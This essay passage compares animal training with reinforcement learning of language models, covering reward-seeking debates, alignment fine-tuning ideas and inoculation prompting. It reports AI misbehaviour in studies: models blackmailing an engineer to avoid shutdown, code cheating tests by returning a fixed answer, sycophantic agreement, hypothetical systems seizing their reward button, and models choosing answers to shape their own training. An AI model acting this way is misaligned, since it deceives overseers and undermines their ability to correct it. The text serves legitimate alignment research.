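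The individual steps still matter, because a program learns from a limited number of trials. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30 percent of the time, a second correct answer 30 percent of the time, and a wrong answer 40 percent of the time. If each answer has its own weight and α is again 1, rewarding the first correct answer once raises it to 55 percent but lowers the second, equally correct answer to 20 percent. Penalizing the wrong answer once raises both correct answers to 39 percent.

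Zhu, Xia and colleagues found a similar pattern in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025). They trained language models on mathematics problems, in some runs only rewarding correct answers and in others only penalizing wrong ones. (Their "negative reinforcement" is what Pryor calls punishment.) Penalties alone improved results whether the models had one attempt at a problem or as many as 256, and often worked as well as standard methods that use both rewards and penalties. Rewards alone improved results with one attempt but hurt them with many, because the answers became less varied.

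This is nearly the opposite of what Pryor observed in animals. However, a penalty only moves probability to other answers that the model was already likely to give, so it helps little if none of those answers are good.

### Whether a trained network wants reward

A dog that sits for biscuits wants the biscuits, but in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that we should not expect a trained network to want reward in the same way. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers the reward without doing the task to doing the task without the reward. If the task is eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward.

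In ordinary policy-gradient training, the training code uses the reward to change the network's weights, and the network itself never receives it. If a network is rewarded for reaching a pizza, for example, the update strengthens whatever computations led it there. Those computations may be about pizza or the smell of melted cheese, and need not represent reward. Turner therefore suggests replacing the word "reward", which sounds like a prize, with "cognition-updater".

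Some of the disagreement comes from confusing the training procedure with the policy it produces. The procedure pushes the average reward upward, but the policy need not have reward as its goal. Similarly, natural selection favored people who left many descendants without making everyone want as many as possible.

Sam Ringer, another LessWrong writer, makes the same point by comparing reinforcement learning to breeding dogs. The breeder asks a hundred dogs to sit, breeds from those that do and kills the rest. Repeating this eventually produces a dog that sits on command, although no dog ever got a biscuit. On this view, training selects behavior and does not offer the model an incentive.

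One reader objected that a breeder needs no idea of how a dog's brain produces sitting, whereas gradient descent, which changes weights in small steps along the gradient, requires knowing how each weight affects the result. In the reader's amended, even more gruesome version, someone asks one dog to sit, watches its brain, alters the brain so that sitting becomes more likely, erases the dog's memories and repeats the process.

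The objection is sound, but the policy-gradient rule is more like breeding than the objection implies. The rule calculates exactly how each weight affected the probability of the action, but not why the action earned its reward. As in breeding, training reveals which actions earn rewards only by trying them. The amended version does better describe how training changes one network's computations from within, which is what the commenter with the stove had in mind.

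Clicker training and neural network training both select among behaviors. The LessWrong essay *Behaviorism* describes reinforcement learning as "evolution writ small" because behaviors spread or die out within one mind according to their consequences, much as mutations do in a population. The important difference is that a dog tastes the biscuit and gets hungry again, while a network may have no counterpart to either.

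### From natural selection to selective breeding

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn that an AI system may not want what its makers trained it for, just as people use contraception even though natural selection favored reproduction. One LessWrong writer has since replied that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because developers choose both the training situations and the behavior they select for. Breeders did the same with dogs, and the results are fairly encouraging. Dogs have lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

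The same writer sees two advantages of gradient descent over breeding. It adjusts every weight toward the training objective, whereas a breeder has to wait for a useful mutation. A language model can also represent an idea like "what people want from a companion", which no dog's genome contains. The writer concedes that a model could have this idea without acting on it, and that a superintelligent dog might reshape the world for the benefit of dogs and ideal owners. The writer thinks no analogy can replace studying trained models themselves.

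Breeding shows that selection can produce friendly animals, but it gives little evidence about what happens when the animal becomes cleverer than the breeder. It also leaves out the learning within an animal's lifetime that Pryor worked with. She could choose which behavior earned a fish but not whether a dolphin liked fish, whereas developers can attach a high score to anything they can measure.

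### The case for reward seekers

In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which a program learns which actions to favor without learning to predict their consequences. A model-based learner predicts consequences and uses the predictions to plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on LessWrong, cites the writer Gwern as arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

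*Reward button alignment* describes a hypothetical AI system that learns and plans somewhat as a brain does, with its reward connected to a physical button on a wall. If engineers let the system learn about the world first, then press the button a few times while it watches, it will come to want the button pressed, much as a person who has tried an addictive drug wants more of it. This should not take millions of presses, because a capable planner can learn from very little experience, just as a person who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can book a table and find the right bus to go back.

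The system could then do useful work in exchange for button presses. But once it became capable enough, it would try to seize the button and stop anyone from interfering, so the essay calls the plan terrible.

Someone pressing the button works like an animal trainer's click, which is a good marker because it is conspicuous and reliably comes just before the reward. Wise notes that the click eventually becomes rewarding to the animal. One remedy in the essay is to hide the button, so that the system connects the reward directly with what it has just done, such as sending a good email. According to the essay, this probably would not make the system safe, since it could still seek power for other reasons.

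A reader doubted even the first step, because some addicts want to be rid of their craving. The essay's author replied that addicts have other desires that compete with their desire for the drug, and that the plan would remove the system's other desires beforehand. That answers the objection for the imagined system, but not for one that keeps other goals.

Turner's distinction is less clear for language models. Even if developers fine-tune a model with a model-free rule, the model has already learned from human writing how people plan and what rewards are, so it may be able to work out what would score well and act on that. This is the best reply to Turner, and it accepts his description of the update rule. If a model sometimes acts on the thought "this will score well", and is often right, the rule strengthens that thought along with everything else that led to the action. Neither side can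 tell from the rule alone how often this will happen.

### Learners that know they are being trained

A model that understands how training works might consider how training will change it. It could choose its answers to protect goals it believes its developers want, but the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

Suppose a model believes that one answer is right but that training rewards another. If it gives its own answer and gets a low reward, the learning rule may make it less honest as well as less likely to give that answer. The model might therefore give the rewarded answer to preserve its honesty, although doing so would already be a little dishonest.

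Pryor welcomed it when an animal understood that someone was teaching it, because training then went faster. If Pryor read the Arabian mare correctly, the mare had worked out that what she did with her ears earned the grain, and used that to get more. There is no sign that the mare considered how the grain would affect her later habits. A model that considered how a reward would affect its later behavior would be more like Flint's housemate, who notices the praise and wonders what it is for.

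A trainer can use the mare's kind of understanding because they both want her to find the right movement. If a model chooses its answers to control what training does to it, its good behavior may not show what it would do once training ends. The update rule could also strengthen this habit. When the expected answer earns a high reward, the rule also makes the reasoning that led to it more likely, including any thought about how to avoid being changed.

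## Animal-training techniques applied to language models

People borrowed from animal trainers to teach machines well before language models. *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning* (1997) describes a mobile robot that learned several tasks through shaping. In 2002, Frédéric Kaplan and colleagues published "Robotic clicker training", about Sony's robot dog AIBO. A related patent, *Training of autonomous robots*, names Pryor as one of the people who popularized clicker training. The trainer used the word "good" as the marker, and a pat on the head or the word "Bravo" as the reward. To teach the robot to dig, the trainer said "good" when it sat down and again when it raised a front paw, then "Bravo" when it dug. Dogs naturally like food, but the inventors had to program AIBO to treat the pat as a reward. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*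 (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER, a system that lets people train a program by pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval. The program learns to predict the person's feedback and picks the action it expects the person to like most.

### Six ideas from a rodent trainer

*Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a LessWrong post of 17 December 2025, applies animal training to language models. Its author, who writes as foodforthought, is a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience training rats and mice. Alex Turner, who argued that trained networks need not have reward as a goal, suggested the project and commented on drafts. The post covers much of the same ground as Pryor but does not mention her. It lists six ideas, starting with the author's favorite.

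| Idea | Practice with animals | Proposal for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Train early | Teach puppies and newly weaned rats, which learn more reliably than adults | Start alignment training as soon as the model does anything recognizably good or bad |
| Use markers | Click or beep at the moment of the right action | Mark the point in the reasoning where the model went right or wrong |
| Show a way out of mistakes | Show the rat which door hid the food, then repeat the trial | Let the model try again from just before the mistake, or show it a better answer |
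| Prevent under-generalization | Train in different places, with different people and distractions | Vary the prompts and settings, and stay close to real use |
| Prevent over-generalization | Reward the response to one cue but not to a similar one | The author calls this "self-evident" |
| Prevent extinction | Keep rewarding the behavior after training ends | Continue alignment training after release |

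The first version of the post assumed that a model's weights keep changing after release in response to each user's feedback. A reader pointed out that current models generally don't work this way. The author corrected the post and moved the ideas that depended on this assumption to the end.

The correction matters most for extinction. A puppy that has learned not to jump on people will start again if nobody at home enforces the rule, because its brain keeps learning. A released model with fixed weights doesn't forget in this way, however long it goes without a reward. Its behavior may drift during a long conversation, but the next conversation starts from the same weights. Further training can still make it forget.

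For models that learn from users, foodforthought proposes adding two temporary adjustments to the weights fixed at release. One would change and fade quickly, the other slowly. foodforthought compares the first to a dog that discovers it can steal food at today's barbecue without concluding that it can steal from the dining table.

Another difference is that animal training depends on the animal's motivation. In *A primer on operant conditioning*, foodforthought explains that training works only if the animal prefers the outcome that follows the wanted behavior. A rat that has eaten its fill has little reason to work for food. The policy-gradient update changes a network's weights whether or not the network has preferences, so developers don't have to maintain an equivalent of hunger.

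Hunger would matter again if a model came to want reward. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares such a model to a hungry dog, which may work harder for its trainer, but only while obedience looks like the best way to get food. If the trainer cannot see the dog, or there is spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less helpful.

### Marking the step that went wrong

A thumbs-down on a long answer provides the training procedure with evidence that something was wrong, but not where. Foodforthought proposes that people mark where the model's reasoning went wrong.

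Suppose a model attempts each problem in ten steps, gets each step right 90 percent of the time, and fails if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, it solves only 35 percent of the problems. A failed solution contains on average about 1.5 wrong steps and 8.5 right ones. Penalizing the whole solution makes all ten steps less likely, while scoring each step would penalize only the wrong ones. A single score can still work, as it does for a chess program that learns only from wins and losses, but it takes more attempts.

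TAMER gives some evidence that prompt feedback speeds early learning. Knox and Stone had nine people train programs to play Tetris by judging individual moves. By the third game, the programs were clearing an average of about 66 lines per game. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had to infer which moves had led to points, reached only about 30 lines after hundreds of games. Most of the trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the program further. Other algorithms eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but only after thousands of games of practice.

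A marker helps an animal cope with a delay before food and work out which behavior earned it. Only the second problem has a clear counterpart in a network, because the developer can store an answer, score it a day later, and apply the same update as if the score had come immediately.

Letting a learner try again may suit networks even better than animals, because a developer can restart a model from any word of its answer, while nobody can return a rat's brain to its state just before a wrong turn. If the first attempt gets a reward of −1 and the second gets +1, and the developer applies both updates together, the updates cancel out for the words the attempts share. Only the words after the restart affect the weights. This supports foodforthought's claim that a second try directs the correction at the mistake.

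Restarts can also locate the mistake. If eight of ten new attempts succeed when the model restarts after step 3, but only one of ten succeeds when it restarts after step 4, then step 4 is probably wrong. Nobody has to read the reasoning, although the extra attempts take computing time.

In practice, developers rely heavily on scores for the final result. In their 2025 mathematics experiments, Zhu, Xia and colleagues rewarded or penalized whole answers, and the models still improved. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in *Teaching Claude Why* that AI companies have "really started scaling" reinforcement learning based on outcomes. Kutasov and Jermyn work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

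The preference for rewarding final results over individual steps makes sense where a computer can check an answer or run a program's tests. Judging each step requires a person, another model or many restarts from that step, and a model may learn to write steps that please the judge without helping to solve the problem. Penalizing a bad thought in the written reasoning is also a safety risk, because it could teach a model to leave the thought out while still acting on it.

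### Training early

Foodforthought's favorite idea is based on the observation that young mammals learn some tasks faster and more reliably than adults. The author speculates that mammals' brains change most easily while the animals depend on their parents, so that what the parents teach them lasts.

Pryor also favored an early start, but she blamed harsh methods for the difficulty of training puppies. In *Don't Shoot the Dog*, she notes that conventional trainers advise waiting until a dog is six months old because they consider a puppy too young to learn. In her view, a puppy is too young only for the choke chain, and with food, praise and petting it can learn almost anything, even before weaning.

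A network has no childhood in this sense. How fast its weights change depends partly on the learning rate, which developers usually lower during training but could raise again. Early lessons might still last longer, as foodforthought suggests, if they affect how the network learns everything afterwards.

Researchers had already tried putting preferences into a model's first training. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* describes experiments that trained small models of 124 million weights on text scored for toxic language, personal information, or violations of a Python style guide. These are properties of a piece of text, which are very different from a lasting set of values.

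Kutasov and colleagues addressed values more directly. They trained a model on artificial documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AI systems behaving well. They did this after the model's initial training and before training it on conversations.

The test placed the model in a fictional scenario where it could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on constitution documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In related experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

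Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, also trained models on documents about their intended behavior, between pretraining and alignment fine-tuning. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

Both results suggest that earlier training can change what a model learns from later training. But neither experiment tested whether documents have a different effect early in a model's training, because the models had already learned from huge amounts of text before they saw the new documents. A proper test would give one model the documents near the beginning of its initial training and another the same documents near the end, with everything else equal.

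Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation unrelated to age. They think Claude had learned from science fiction how an AI is likely to behave, and fell back on this when its safety training did not cover a situation. The new stories gave it better examples to follow.

### Varying the setting

A dog that learns in a class at the park to sit on command may not sit at home, because it cannot tell whether the cue was the word, the park or the cookie in the trainer's hand. A network can make the same mistake, because a training update can strengthen its response to irrelevant features of the training situation as well as to the intended cue.

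Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in Claude. Anthropic's safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools. In the blackmail test, the model instead acted on its own, with access to a company's email. In a similar test, Claude also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a different name.

The researchers first trained Claude on scenarios resembling their tests. About 10,000 examples in which the AI declined to misbehave reduced the average rate of misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with roughly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1 percent.

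However, training on such close copies did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on scenarios of this kind, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. The training made the test less useful for detecting problems but left most of those problems in place.

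Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user facing an ethical dilemma improved the test results as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, with only a twenty-eighth as much data. The resulting model also did best overall in an automated audit.

The researchers then took existing training conversations, kept each user's request, and added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Mixing these conversations into the training produced a small but significant improvement on the tests, even though in them the model still talked to a user and did not act on its own. This supports dog trainers' advice to vary irrelevant features.

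The advice conversations draw less on animal training. Their quality depended heavily on a step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, whose principles a trainer could not explain to a dog. Without that step, the trained model misbehaved 19 percent of the time instead of about 1 percent.

### Putting misbehavior on cue

Pryor discovered the method of putting an unwanted behavior on cue while training Makua, a bottlenose dolphin, to wear suction cups over his eyes for a demonstration of sonar. Makua disliked the cups, and when he saw them he began sinking to the bottom of the tank and staying there for up to five minutes. In *Don't Shoot the Dog*, Pryor recalls that she blew the whistle and gave him a bunch of fish for sinking. Makua let out a bubble the size of a basketball, which she took as a sign of surprise, and came up to eat.

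Soon he was sinking on purpose. Pryor then introduced an underwater sound and rewarded him only if he sank when he heard it. He stopped sinking at other times, and later accepted the blindfold without trouble.

Inoculation prompting resembles this method. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned models on examples that combined a useful skill with a bad habit. One programming problem asked for a function that finds a number's smallest prime divisor, and included a test in which the input 10 should give 2. The example solution returned 2 for every number. To keep the model from learning such tricks, the researchers added an instruction to each training prompt saying that the code should pass only the given test and fail on everything else. They removed the instruction after training. The model then cheated less and wrote more correct programs than one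 trained on the same examples without the instruction.

The researchers tried the technique in four settings and averaged the results over at least five training runs in most cases.

| Model | Useful skill | Bad habit in the examples | Result with inoculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2 7B | Programming | Code that passes only the visible test | With two of four instructions, the model wrote more correct programs than before training, although every example cheated |
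| Llama 3 8B | Rating restaurant reviews | Higher ratings for reviews that mention ambiance | The best instruction recovered most of the lost accuracy |
| Gemma 2B | Finding greatest common divisors | Always agreeing with the user's solution | Most instructions to treat the user as correct reduced false agreement, often with a small loss of accuracy |
| Qwen 2 7B | Writing persuasive replies | Insults | Four of five instructions reduced harassment more than a safety instruction added only after training |

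Tan and colleagues studied the technique at the same time and named it. According to Wichers and colleagues, they found that it can prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly more generally. The technique can also make a model learn only one of two traits in its training data.

The likely explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. In the earlier example of a program that sits or stands, rewarding a sit changed the weight by 1 − p, where p was the chance that the program would sit anyway. The same formula applies when a model learns by imitating examples. One example of cheating changes the weight by 0.98 if the model cheats 2 percent of the time under an ordinary prompt, but by only 0.10 if the added instruction already makes it cheat 90 percent of the time.

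This explanation predicts that the instructions that provoke the most misbehavior before training should protect best against learning it. Wichers and colleagues found this relationship, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But some instructions protected the Qwen model from learning to cheat on programming problems even though none made it cheat before training, so the explanation is incomplete.

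Kutasov and colleagues used the same principle in reverse by putting an instruction to be ruthless before examples of good behavior. The instruction made misbehavior more likely, so the model had more to learn from each good example. They report that this reduced misbehavior further.

An important difference is that Pryor gave Makua nothing for sinking without the sound, so the uncued behavior faded. In inoculation prompting, every training example includes the cue, so nothing teaches the model to behave well without it. A dog that heard "speak" and got food every time it barked might well keep barking without the cue. Inoculation prompting works on a language model because the model already understands the instruction. It also prevents a habit from forming, whereas Pryor was getting rid of one that Makua already had.

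Part of the effect may come from the model tying everything it learns to the unusual training prompt, so that the bad habit disappears when the prompt is removed. This would fit the small loss of accuracy on greatest common divisors. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because Wichers and colleagues found that irrelevant instructions, such as one not to write code in C#, protected the model much less. The models also kept most of the useful skill under ordinary prompts.

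A more serious problem is that a chatbot's developers don't control the cue. Pryor's method ends with the trainer never giving the cue again, but a chatbot's users write their own prompts. They could deliberately ask for the bad behavior, or use words close enough to the training instruction to trigger it. Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation sometimes made models more willing to comply with harmful requests.

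Pryor lost control of a cue herself. She hung a towel on the inside doorknob of a room to tell Peter, a toy poodle puppy, that nobody would answer his barking. This worked for three days, until Peter learned to jump up and pull the towel down, after which he felt free to bark.

The technique is also sensitive to wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced false agreement on the mathematics task, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective. Most instructions to praise the user reduced praise but not false agreement. In some cases, longer training weakened the protection.

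All four settings used small models and examples with a bad habit that the researchers could describe in advance. Describing the habit is harder when a model finds new ways to cheat during reinforcement learning, because a developer cannot ask for a trick that nobody has noticed yet. Wichers and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, but they cite Azarbal and colleagues, who reduced cheating there with a similar method.
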